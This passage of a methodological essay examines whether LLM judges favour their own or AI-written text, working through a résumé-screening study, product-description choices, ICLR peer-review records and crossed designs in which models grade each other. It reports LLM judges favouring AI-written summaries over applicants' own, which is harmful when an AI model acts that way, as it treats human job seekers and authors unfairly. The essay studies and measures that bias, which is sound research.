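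The two findings are compatible. Reviewers who added 0.3 points to every AI paper would produce both if the AI papers in *LLM-REVal* were about as good as the human-written ones and those at ICAIS were much worse. Reviewers with no favouritism would also produce both if the AI papers in *LLM-REVal* instead read slightly better than the human-written ones.

### The hiring study

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tries to remove the quality gap by having people and models describe the same candidates. Xu and colleagues (not the group behind the debiasing proof) started with 2,484 anonymised résumés that job seekers had written before LLMs were widely used. After cleaning, 2,245 remained, covering 24 occupations. Each opened with a short summary in which the applicant described their background and aims.

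The researchers removed this summary, gave the rest of the résumé to each of nine LLMs and asked for a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then judged pairs of summaries of the same candidate, one its own and the other by the applicant or another model. It received only the two summaries, in random order, and chose the stronger candidate.

#### Raw and adjusted preference

The raw measure is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose its own summary minus the percentage in which it chose the other. Against human summaries, eight of the nine models, all but the smallest (LLaMA-3.2-1B), scored between 26 and 98 points. A score of 98 means the judge chose its own summary in 99 pairs out of 100.

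Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect better writing, so they also estimated the preference with a regression that adjusts for features of the text. The adjusted preference was 82 points for GPT-4o, 79 for LLaMA-3.3-70B and 72 for DeepSeek-V3. It was much weaker for smaller models, at 28 points for Mistral-7B and 11.6 for LLaMA-3.2-3B.

#### Do text features capture quality?

The adjustment uses two kinds of features. One comes from LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and verbs and scores a text for qualities such as confidence and emotional tone. The other measures how closely a summary matches the rest of the résumé in wording and meaning. Neither kind directly measures whether the summary mentions what an employer would want to know.

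That is a serious gap, because the models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé. In one example from the study, the applicant's summary mentions a friendly and outgoing attitude and a wish to work in customer service. GPT-4o's summary of the same person includes fluency in English and Twi, a degree from Ohio State University, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A judge that sees only these two texts and is told to weigh skills and experience has good reason to choose the second. The overlap measures would capture some of this difference, but a summary can repeat much of a résumé without including its most impressive parts.

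The adjustment can also make favouritism look smaller than it is. If a judge favours its own work because it gives higher scores to a certain tone, adjusting for tone removes part of the favouritism that the study is meant to measure. Adjusted preference could therefore be higher or lower than true favouritism.

A second experiment dealt with the information problem more directly. The models revised the applicant's own summary, with instructions to keep every claim and add none. Most still preferred their own versions, but less strongly. The regression coefficients imply that GPT-4o's adjusted preference fell from 82 points to 49, LLaMA-3.3-70B's from 79 to 69 and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 64. At least for GPT-4o, much of the original preference seems to have depended on how the summaries in the first experiment were written. The remaining preference could still reflect better writing, since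 the models were also told to make the text clearer.

#### Human raters

To measure quality independently of the models, eighteen people recruited online each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B consistently chose their own summary over the applicant's even when the human raters preferred the applicant's. This comparison is better evidence of favouritism than the regression because it doesn't depend on a list of text features.

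However, the human raters and the models had different tasks. The raters had a link to the full résumé and chose the summary that represented it more effectively, while the models chose the stronger candidate without seeing the résumé. The raters could therefore prefer a modest but accurate summary that the models rejected, even if the models showed no favouritism. The measure is also noisy because only three people rated each type of comparison.

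Another result suggests that quality does not fully explain the preference. When Xu and colleagues told the judges to focus on a résumé's content and ignore whether a person or an AI had written it, the adjusted preference fell from 79 points to 30 for LLaMA-3.3-70B, from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. The résumé summaries had not changed, so LLaMA's drop is hard to explain if it had been choosing on quality alone.

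#### Simulated shortlisting

To estimate the practical effect, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring 30 times in each of the 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five candidates twice, once with the human-written summary and once with one written by the judge. The judge shortlisted four of the ten entries, so an unbiased judge would average two of each kind. Across three judges, entries with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

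The simulation included no summaries by other models, so it shows an advantage over applicants who write their own summaries but doesn't test for one over applicants who use a different LLM from the employer's. The advantage would probably be smaller in a real pool, where candidates' qualifications differ as well as their summaries.

#### Models against each other

Comparisons between two models' summaries are a better test of own-model favouritism, because both texts are machine-written. The raw results were mixed:

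| Judge | Rival | Preference for own summary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA-3.3-70B | +69 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28 points |
| GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3-70B | +45 points |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 points |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | +1.6 points |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −6.7 points |

DeepSeek preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 28 points, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek's, by 39 points. The subtraction used for A and B puts the two models' combined favouritism at 28 − 39 = −11 points. Since both judges preferred DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek's preference for its own is not a sign of favouritism.

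For DeepSeek and LLaMA, the same calculation gives +62 points, but LLaMA had almost no preference in either of its comparisons. Because the order was random, a judge that often picks whichever summary comes first would produce this near-even split. The 62 points might then mainly show that DeepSeek distinguished between the summaries and LLaMA did not.

After adjustment for text features, DeepSeek preferred its own summaries by 15.5 points over LLaMA's and 12 over GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek's to its own. When the human raters' choices were the benchmark, none of the three models showed statistically significant favouritism, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. For example, LLaMA's estimated preference for its own summaries over GPT-4o's was 12.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −21.9 to 47.3.

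The hiring study therefore gives strong evidence that most of these judges prefer AI summaries to human ones, and weaker evidence that differences in quality don't fully explain the preference. It gives little consistent evidence that a judge favours summaries from its own model over those from other models.

### A shared preference in product descriptions

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern outside hiring in *AI–AI bias*. They tested whether LLMs that help people choose products or academic papers favour items described by another LLM. The study covered 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. Each item had one human description and one by each of five models, and the same five models chose between the human and AI versions. All five preferred AI text more than people did, at least for products. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 77% to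 95% of cases, while human judges chose them in 36%.

Both groups of judges compared the same descriptions, so the quality of the descriptions alone cannot explain the gap of 41 to 59 percentage points. As in the four-cell table, the gap combines the models' preference for AI text with people's preference for human text. People chose GPT-4's description 36% of the time. If they were neutral, that description was usually the worse one. If they instead disliked its style, some of the gap comes from that dislike.

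The first version of *AI-AI Bias* (2024) was subtitled "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content". The published subtitle refers to communications generated by LLMs in general, which fits the data better. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the choices and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than predicted from each text's general appeal and each judge's general preference. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so a small own-model effect remains possible. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

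### How to build the comparison group

#### Old enough to be human

The safest human texts were written before people had access to capable LLMs, as the résumés in the hiring study were. Recent texts may contain undisclosed AI writing, which makes favouritism look smaller. If a fraction c of the "human" texts is AI-written, the difference-in-differences shrinks from a + p to (1 − c)(a + p). If one text in five were mislabelled, the 0.9 points in the worked example would become 0.72.

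If the old texts were public, the judges may have been trained on them, and LLM judges tend to overrate familiar text. This would raise the human texts' scores and hide a preference for AI writing. It would also distort the estimate of f(A) if one judge had been trained on more of the texts than the other. Unpublished texts, such as archived coursework, reduce the risk. References to old events or methods can also reveal a text's age, so the AI writers should work from material from the same period.

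#### The same task and the same information

The quality of the human work cancels out in the formulas, but it cancels exactly only if judges respond to quality in the same way across the whole scale. The result depends less on that assumption when the human work closely matches the models' work. The best way to match them is to give people and models the same brief, source material and length limit.

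*LLM-REVal* matched human and AI papers by keyword, but their content still differed. Human papers whose abstracts contained more words such as "bias", "risk" and "failure" received lower scores, while AI papers with more of these words received higher ones. The hiring study compared human and AI summaries for the same candidate but did not match their length. The models had to write 30 to 80 words, while the applicants' summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, and a quarter had 84 or more.

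#### A third group by other models

The comparison group should also include texts by a model, C, that is not a judge and is unrelated to judges A and B. Both judges may prefer AI writing, but because A and C are both AI models, that preference cancels out when C's texts replace the human-written ones in the formula for f(A).

Suppose A scores its own texts 1.6 points higher than B does, C's texts 1.0 higher and human texts 0.4 higher. With C's texts as the baseline, A's favouritism is 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 points. With human texts as the baseline, it appears to be 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 points. The extra 0.6 points are how much more strongly A prefers AI writing than B does. A study that used only human texts as the baseline would wrongly count them as own-model favouritism.

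#### Human judges who do not know the author

Human judges can supply the missing information about a shared preference only if their own bias is small or known. A label alone can bias them. In a 2026 article in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg tested how readers respond to short stories with true and false authorship labels. According to MITSMR Middle East, a business magazine, each of 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes.

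Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher in quality than the human-written ones, and liked them most when they believed a person had written them. The same story appeared under both true and false labels, so its quality cannot explain why the human label helped. It is less certain that the AI stories' advantage holds generally, because it depends on three stories of each kind.

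Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes research in which people judged creative writing more harshly when they believed an AI had written it, and the effect was hard to remove. In an experiment described in Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025), Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals asked 556 people and a panel of LLMs which of two texts better captured a given style, and sometimes swapped the author labels. Perceived authorship swayed both the people and the LLMs. *Label Effects* (2026) found that LLM judges, like human readers, pay close attention to source labels, especially labels that name a human author.

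A study of favouritism should hide each text's author from every judge, human or AI. People may still guess the author from the style, so the researcher can ask for their guesses after scoring. The researcher can then check whether texts they took for AI scored lower than others of the same kind. Lower scores would only suggest bias, because readers may guess "AI" whenever they think a text is bad. A separate test with randomly assigned author labels gives a better estimate of how much believing a text is by AI affects its score.

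If the human judges did see the labels, the label test allows a partial correction. Suppose people in that test take 0.4 points off a text when its label says AI. That would account for 0.4 of the 0.9 points in the four-cell example. The other 0.5 could be the AI judge's preference for AI writing, or people's preference for human prose even without a label.

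## Working from existing records: the peer-review case

Commissioning matched texts and recruiting blind judges is slow and expensive, so researchers often turn to existing records. Conference archives hold thousands of ratings of papers whose authors and reviewers decided for themselves whether to use AI. Sharma and colleagues used over 125,000 paper-review pairs to test whether AI-assisted reviews are more favourable to AI-assisted papers. The pairs come from ICLR 2024 and 2025, ICML 2025, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Most of the argument depends on the ICLR data, because ICLR keeps rejected papers public, while the other archives contain mostly accepted ones.

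The archives don't record who used AI, so Sharma and colleagues inferred it from word choice. Their detector treats a text as a mixture of two word distributions, (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is typical of human writing and Q of LLM writing. It finds the share α that makes the text's words most probable. They count a paper or review as AI-assisted if α is above 0.15. This label doesn't show which model was used, so the data can reveal a preference for AI writing but not own-model favouritism.

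### Earlier evidence of leniency

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, had already studied half of this question with a quasi-experiment, which uses comparable groups found in existing records instead of creating them at random. They took 3,357 ICLR 2024 papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and two human ones, and compared each paper's scores. Scores from AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.19. Where another human reviewer had given the paper the lowest possible score, the difference was 0.45 points.

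They also matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper that had only human reviews. The two papers in each pair had the same scores except for one. Among borderline papers, where the shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, those with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 4.9 percentage points higher than their matches. This second result is fragile because it could lose statistical significance if some hidden trait raised the odds of getting an AI-assisted review by just 7% within a matched pair.

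Not every analysis finds leniency. *MELD* (2026), which introduces a different detector, reports that flagged and unflagged reviews had similar ratings after calibration, with differences of +0.5 percentile points at ICLR 2024 and −0.7 at ICLR 2025. A 0.14-point increase in rating would equal about 2 percentile points, so the size of the leniency seems to depend on how researchers detect AI text and compare ratings.

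Russo Latona and colleagues did not sort the papers by whether their authors had used AI, so their result can show leniency but not favouritism. Testing for favouritism requires labelling the papers this way as well, which Sharma and colleagues did.

### Four averages and a regression

With both labels, the ICLR ratings for 2024 and 2025 form a table with four cells:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Gap |
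|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

The difference-in-differences is 0.63 − 0.25 = 0.38 points. As in the earlier four-cell example, it adds together any favouritism on the AI side and any on the human side. But both judges in that example read the same texts. In the ICLR table, the 4.15 and the 4.78 come from partly different papers, so some of the 0.63 gap could be a difference in the papers' quality.

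Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, found that ICLR 2026 papers with more AI text received worse reviews, and presented this as the opposite of LLMs preferring their own output. The lower scores don't rule out such a preference, because weaker work can score lower even when reviewers are biased in its favour, as with the ICAIS papers.

Research area is one possible confounder. Some areas may attract both more AI use and lower ratings. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for it with a regression:

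rating = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃PR + area effect

P is 1 if the paper is AI-assisted, and R is 1 if the review is. The coefficient β₁ is the difference AI assistance in the paper makes under human reviewers, and β₂ is how much more lenient AI-assisted reviews are than human ones towards human-written papers. The interaction term, β₃, is the extra leniency when both the paper and the review are AI-assisted. Its estimate is +0.376 (95% interval 0.221 to 0.532), almost the same as the unadjusted 0.38, so research area explains very little of the extra leniency.

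To read β₃ as a causal effect, Sharma and colleagues assume that, among papers with the same area and AI label, whether a review is AI-assisted is unrelated to the rating the paper would otherwise get. A slightly weaker assumption would be enough. AI-assisted reviews could go to better papers, as long as the difference in quality was the same in both rows, because it would then cancel. But if AI-assisted papers with AI-assisted reviews were unusually good for their row, we would mistake their quality for favouritism.

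### Comparing reviews of the same paper

A better comparison uses the 10,945 papers that received both kinds of review. For each paper, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the average rating from human reviews from the average rating from AI-assisted reviews, which removes the effect of the paper's quality. The mean difference was 0.340 points for the 405 AI-assisted papers and 0.244 for the human-written ones. The extra favour shown to AI-assisted papers was therefore 0.096 points (p = 0.058), about a quarter of the regression's figure.

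The within-paper estimate of leniency is close to the regression's for human-written papers (0.244 against 0.253), but much lower for AI-assisted papers (0.340 against 0.629). This may be because the AI-assisted papers with AI-assisted reviews were better than those with human reviews, or because papers with both kinds of review are unusual. The within-paper comparison assumes that these papers are typical, and that reviewers who used AI would have treated human-written and AI-assisted papers alike without it.

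A p-value just above 0.05 does not rule out favouritism. It comes from a one-tailed rank test, but applying it to the difference in means implies a standard error of about 0.06 and a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.22. On the separate soundness score, which runs from 1 to 4, the extra kindness was +0.080 (p = 0.029), though this was one of several scores tested.

### How leniency can look like favouritism

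Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers benefit more because more of them are weak. Suppose AI-assisted reviews add 0.5 points to every weak paper, whoever wrote it, and nothing to any other. If 70% of AI-assisted papers are weak, they gain 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points on average. If 30% of human-written papers are weak, they gain 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. The 0.20-point difference is a spurious interaction. It makes AI-assisted reviews appear to favour AI-assisted papers, although they treat all weak papers alike.

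Comparing reviews of the same paper does not remove this problem, because every weak paper in the example still gets 0.5 points more from its AI-assisted review than from its human one, and the AI-assisted group contains more weak papers. The fix is to compare papers of similar quality. Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper, used its rating as a measure of quality, and compared the remaining reviews.

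By this measure, 52% of AI-assisted papers were weak (rated 3 or lower), compared with 27.5% of human-written ones. Weak papers scored about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human ones, and the gap almost disappeared for better papers. Putting these figures into the example gives 0.45 × (0.52 − 0.275) = 0.11 points of spurious favouritism. That is enough to explain all of the 0.096 from the within-paper comparison, but less than a third of the 0.376 from the regression. The rest of the 0.376 probably comes from differences between the papers in each cell rather than from leniency towards weak work.

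There is independent evidence that LLMs overrate weak papers whoever wrote them. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) used GPT-5-mini to review 1,441 papers from NeurIPS 2022 and ICLR 2023. The model inflated the ratings of weaker papers and agreed more closely with people on stronger ones. Authors submitted these papers before ChatGPT came out, so a preference for AI writing is an unlikely explanation.

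### What the quality groups can show

If Sharma and colleagues are right, the extra kindness should disappear among papers of similar quality. These are their within-paper results for each group:

| Rating in the review set aside | AI-assisted papers | Human-written papers | Extra kindness to AI-assisted papers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | 2,595 | +0.038 | 0.332 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | +0.082 | 0.292 |
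| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.090 | 0.524 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | 1,287 | +0.369 | 0.137 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the groups are small. With only 29 AI-assisted papers in the top group, the true difference there could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.0. The four differences average +0.05 when weighted by the number of AI-assisted papers in each group. This is about half the original 0.096, as we would expect if leniency towards weak papers explained part of it, but the data are too noisy to tell how much.

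Running the regression separately in each group gives an interaction of about 0.1 for the weakest papers, 0.5 for those rated 5 or 6, and 0.2 for the strongest. It is significant only for the middle group. Sharma and colleagues attribute the overall interaction to middle-quality papers when discussing this result, but to lower-quality papers in their summary. The within-paper results for the middle-rated papers are close to zero, so the 0.5 may again come from comparing different papers.

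#### One human rating is a rough measure of quality

Grouping papers by a single human rating only partly controls for quality, because single ratings are noisy. Human reviewers rate AI-assisted papers 0.97 points lower on average, so an AI-assisted paper with a 3 is more likely to deserve it than a human-written paper with a 3, which may just have had a harsh reviewer. If 40% of the variation in single ratings reflected real differences in quality, AI-assisted papers would still be about 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.58 points worse on average than human-written papers with the same rating. The grouping would then remove less than half of the quality gap.

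This may also explain another result. Among papers rated 3 or lower, the remaining human reviewers scored AI-assisted papers about a point below human-written ones. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as human reviewers penalising weak AI-assisted papers, but those papers may have been worse than the human-written ones.

If human reviewers do penalise AI text, the measure has the opposite problem and can miss real favouritism. Human reviewers might give a 3 to an AI-assisted paper that deserves a 5, which would group it with human-written papers that deserve a 3. If AI-assisted reviews are lenient only to papers that really are weak, this paper would get less of that leniency than the others in its group. Favouritism towards AI text could make up the difference, and the comparison would show nothing unusual.

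### Why accepted papers do not settle the question

Sharma and colleagues also ran the regression on accepted ICLR papers alone. The interaction fell to +0.134 and was no longer significant (p = 0.301). However, only 164 of the 23,590 pairs combined an AI-assisted paper with an AI-assisted review. The 95% interval, from −0.120 to 0.387, still includes the 0.376 found in the full data, so we can't conclude that the effect is smaller among accepted papers.

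Acceptance also depends on the ratings under study. A paper is more likely to be accepted if its human reviewers happen to be generous, and their ratings seem to matter more than those in AI-assisted reviews. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, 77.7% of human ratings agreed with the final decision, compared with 73.8% of AI-assisted ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a similar pattern for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time.

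Among accepted papers, luck has therefore raised the ratings in human reviews more than those in AI-assisted reviews, which makes AI-assisted reviews look less lenient. This would not affect the interaction if it happened equally for both kinds of paper. But 32% of the reviews of human-written papers are of accepted papers, compared with only 20% for AI-assisted papers, so the AI-assisted papers that got in may have needed more luck. If luck narrowed the gap between AI-assisted and human reviews by 0.3 points for human-written papers and by 0.5 for AI-assisted ones, it would hide 0.2 points of favouritism.

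The other conferences offer a further check, because most of their public papers were accepted. Sharma and colleagues describe those results as null in their main text, but their appendix gives an interaction of +0.183 for NeurIPS 2025, on a six-point scale, with a p-value of 0.031. The within-paper differences point the same way:

| Papers | AI-assisted papers | Extra kindness to AI-assisted papers | One-tailed p-value |
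|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024–2025, accepted only | 94 | +0.121 | 0.16 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 29 | +0.269 | 0.14 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 66 | +0.151 | 0.10 |

None of the three results is significant alone, but combining their p-values with Stouffer's method, which pools evidence from separate samples, gives about 0.03. This is weak evidence from few papers, and some of it could still reflect leniency towards the weaker accepted papers. But it does not support the claim that the pattern disappears after acceptance.

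### Reviews written entirely by an LLM

In an AI-assisted review, the reviewer may have copied the LLM's rating, changed it, or used the LLM only to polish the prose. To study the LLM alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review random samples of papers, using each conference's own guidelines. GPT-4o reviewed every paper in the samples, so reviewers' choices about when to use AI could not affect which papers it rated. The researchers avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the original reviews.

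For ICLR 2025, GPT-4o scored 60 AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and 480 human-written papers 1.62 points higher. The difference between these gaps, 0.625 points (p = 0.002), is more than six times the within-paper figure for AI-assisted reviews.

Most or all of this difference could come from how GPT-4o uses the scale, since it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer who gave every paper exactly 6.5 would favour nobody, but would exceed the human ratings by more on the papers people rated lower. With the human averages in the first table, that reviewer would appear to favour AI-assisted papers by 5.12 − 4.15 = 0.97 points. GPT-4o's figure of 0.625 is smaller, so favouritism isn't needed to explain it.

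Accepted papers are more useful because human reviewers gave the AI-assisted and human-written ones nearly identical averages (6.48 and 6.47), so a compressed scale should affect both groups equally. Across 75 AI-assisted and 300 human-written accepted papers at ICLR 2025, GPT-4o's extra leniency toward the AI-assisted papers was −0.038. It was +0.025 at NeurIPS and +0.015 at ICML, where the scales were shorter and nearly all the papers studied had been accepted. GPT-4o's ratings also had no influence on which papers were accepted. These results are the best evidence in the study against a large preference for AI writing, although GPT-4o rarely gave ratings outside the 6-to-7 range, which left little room for a preference to show.

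Newer models may not share GPT-4o's leniency. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 papers, a third of them rejected, with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Only Gemini scored the rejected papers significantly higher than people did, with a median of 6. The median was 4 for GPT-5.4, Claude and the human reviewers. Leniency towards weak papers should therefore produce a smaller spurious interaction with GPT-5.4 and Claude than with GPT-4o.

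### Errors in the AI labels

Detection errors usually make favouritism look smaller, just as undisclosed AI writing in a human comparison group does. The AI-assisted group is especially vulnerable to these errors because it is small, making up only about 3% of the ICLR pairs. Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that GPTZero, the commercial detector they used, wrongly flagged 1.7% of human reviews. If Sharma and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged human-written papers at the same rate, more than half of the papers it labelled "AI-assisted" would be human-written. True favouritism of 0.30 points would then be measured as about 0.13.

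Flagged papers score almost a point lower under human reviewers, so the label clearly isn't random, but it may partly pick out a writing style common in weak papers. The detector's reference texts also differ from full papers and reviews, because they were computer-science abstracts and LLM paraphrases of them.

Two detectors can disagree widely on the same reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares its method with EditLens, Pangram's detector, on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. EditLens labelled 24% of them as fully AI-generated, 32% as human text refined by an LLM and 44% as human. Sem-Detect's figures were 5%, 61% and 34%. Nobody knows the true labels, so the comparison cannot show which is right. A researcher could still repeat the analysis with each detector and see whether the interaction changes.

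Both the detectors and the data are changing. In a post about its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, NeurIPS cites audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, if papers labelled AI-assisted were as rare as they were at ICLR, only about 3% of them would be false positives. Pangram scored 273 of the 969 position papers as 100% AI. If the labels are right, newer archives could supply far more AI-written papers than the 405 in the ICLR comparison.

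### Reviewers decide whether to use AI

Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for the paper but not for the reviewer. Reviewers who use LLMs may be less experienced, more rushed or more generous. Generosity towards all papers cancels out. But if these reviewers also mind LLM prose less, the interaction between LLM use in papers and in reviews would reflect their taste, even if an LLM never influenced a rating.

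Reviewers may also decide whether to use an LLM after seeing the paper. If some do so when a paper looks machine-written and too weak to deserve their time, AI-assisted papers with AI-assisted reviews would be worse on average than other AI-assisted papers, and the regression would understate any favouritism. If reviewers instead turned to AI for difficult but promising papers, the regression would overstate it.

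A ban doesn't remove this problem. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that 398 ICML 2026 reviewers broke the rules on LLM use and that the conference rejected 497 papers connected with them.

ICLR's public records contain only final ratings, which reviewers could change after reading the authors' replies and each other's reviews. Sharma and colleagues point out that most ratings stay the same and that discussion tends to bring reviewers closer together, which should weaken an interaction rather than create one. This would be a good defence if they had found favouritism, but they conclude that there is none, and discussion could have hidden some.

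### How much of the conclusion survives

Sharma and colleagues show convincingly that the raw 0.38-point difference does not measure favouritism. Most of it disappears when both reviews are of the same paper, and leniency towards weak papers can explain the rest. The evidence for some leniency is fairly good. Sharma's team and Russo Latona's team used different detectors and both found it when comparing reviews of the same paper, although *MELD* found almost none.

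Their stronger claim, that the interaction is spurious "rather than genuine preferential treatment", goes beyond the data. The within-paper results are compatible with no favouritism, but also with an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points. Detection errors and discussion between reviewers could have made the estimate smaller than the true effect. An effect of 0.2 points would be more than half the regression's initial estimate, and larger than the average leniency that Russo Latona and colleagues found.

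More archive data of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not control for the reviewers' choices. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* describes an experiment under way at NeurIPS 2026 that addresses this by randomly assigning volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended LLM help or with structured LLM help. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, then assess the results without knowing which reviewers had help.

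The experiment is meant to measure the quality of reviews, but researchers could also use its ratings to test for favouritism if they labelled the papers as AI-assisted or human-written. They should compare reviewers by assigned condition, even if some ignored it, because grouping them by actual AI use would let their own choices affect the comparison. Random assignment would make the groups of reviewers comparable, but the AI-assisted papers could still be worse than the human-written ones. If one group of reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers, that could produce a spurious interaction, so the researchers would also need a measure of paper quality that doesn't come from the reviewers.

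## Having every judge score every generator

When one judge does all the grading, a researcher can assume that it favours its own answers more and that those answers are worse, or the reverse, and still predict the same scores. A crossed design, in which every judge scores every generator's outputs, removes this ambiguity. If an essay by model A were half a point better, judges B and C would score it higher too. A's favouritism affects only the scores A gives, so changing it could not offset the rise in B's and C's scores.

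Two models are too few to separate quality from favouritism, as the earlier table of two worlds showed. With n models there are n² average scores, and the additive model has 3n − 1 unknowns: the overall average μ, n − 1 qualities, n − 1 leniencies and n favouritism terms. (Quality and leniency are measured relative to an average, so the last value in each set follows from the others.) Two models give 4 scores for 5 unknowns, while three give 9 scores for 8, so three is the minimum unless human-written texts replace the third model. This count assumes that a judge's only bias towards particular generators is favouring its own work.

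### Three models that grade each other

Suppose three models give each other these average scores:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's work | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| B's work | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| C's work | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

B is the only fair judge of the three and C is the most biased, but a simple measure of favouritism makes B look badly biased and C look fair. The measure is a judge's score for its own work minus the other judges' average for the same work, which gives +0.25 for A, +1.25 for B and 0 for C.

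The simple measure fails because it ignores leniency, which we can estimate from the cells where nobody is grading their own work. A and B both grade C's work, and B scores it 1 point higher. A and C both grade B's work, and C scores it half a point lower. If we set A's leniency at 0, B's is +1 and C's is −0.5. Subtracting each judge's leniency relative to the other two gives the true favouritism:

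| Judge | Own score minus others' average | Leniency relative to the others | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| B | +1.25 | +1.25 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

The first and last columns have the same average, 0.5, because the judges' leniencies relative to the other judges always sum to zero. The simple measure therefore gives the correct average favouritism for the panel but assigns it to the wrong judges.

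The ninth score provides a check. B and C both grade A's work, and the gap between their scores should equal the gap implied by the other two comparisons, which is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. It does here because the example follows the additive model exactly. In real data, a mismatch larger than chance would explain would mean that some judge grades another model's work unusually generously or harshly.

### The same problem in psychology

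Psychologists faced this problem when they studied whether people see themselves too favourably. Kwan, John and colleagues (2004) describe two rival definitions of self-enhancement. Leon Festinger's is seeing yourself more positively than you see others, and Gordon Allport's is seeing yourself more positively than others see you. Applied to LLM judges, Festinger's definition compares scores from the same judge, which cancels its leniency, but a judge whose own output is better will still seem to favour itself. Allport's compares different judges' scores for the same output, which cancels quality, but a judge that is lenient to every model will still seem to favour itself.

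Kwan and colleagues instead divided a person's self-rating into three parts. The perceiver effect is how positively the person sees people in general, and the target effect is how positively people in general see that person. The remainder is unique self-perception. These parts correspond to leniency, quality and favouritism in the additive model. In *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias*, Kwan, John and colleagues later compared this approach with the two older ones in four studies, one of them on rankings.

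### Five models on MT-bench

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, published a complete table of this kind. Five models answered the MT-bench questions and graded each other's answers from 1 to 10:

| | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT's answers | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.81 | 7.91 |
| Gemini's answers | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.98 | 8.02 |
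| Claude's answers | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 9.06 | 7.96 |
| Llama's answers | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 8.71 | 7.87 |
| Qwen's answers | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 8.39 | 8.02 |

We can fit the additive model to the 20 scores that judges gave to other models' work, then compare each judge's score for its own work with the score the fit predicts. The next table shows the results, along with the same calculation for only the three strongest models.

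| Judge | Own score minus others' average | Favouritism, five models | Favouritism, three strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.06 | +0.80 | +0.67 |
| Gemini | +1.41 | +0.36 | −0.03 |
| Claude | −0.12 | +0.33 | +0.13 |
| Llama | +1.06 | +0.23 | |
| Qwen | +1.11 | +1.69 | |

By the simple measure, Gemini favours its own work most and GPT hardly favours its own at all. But Gemini scores every generator's work generously, while GPT scores strictly except when judging its own work.

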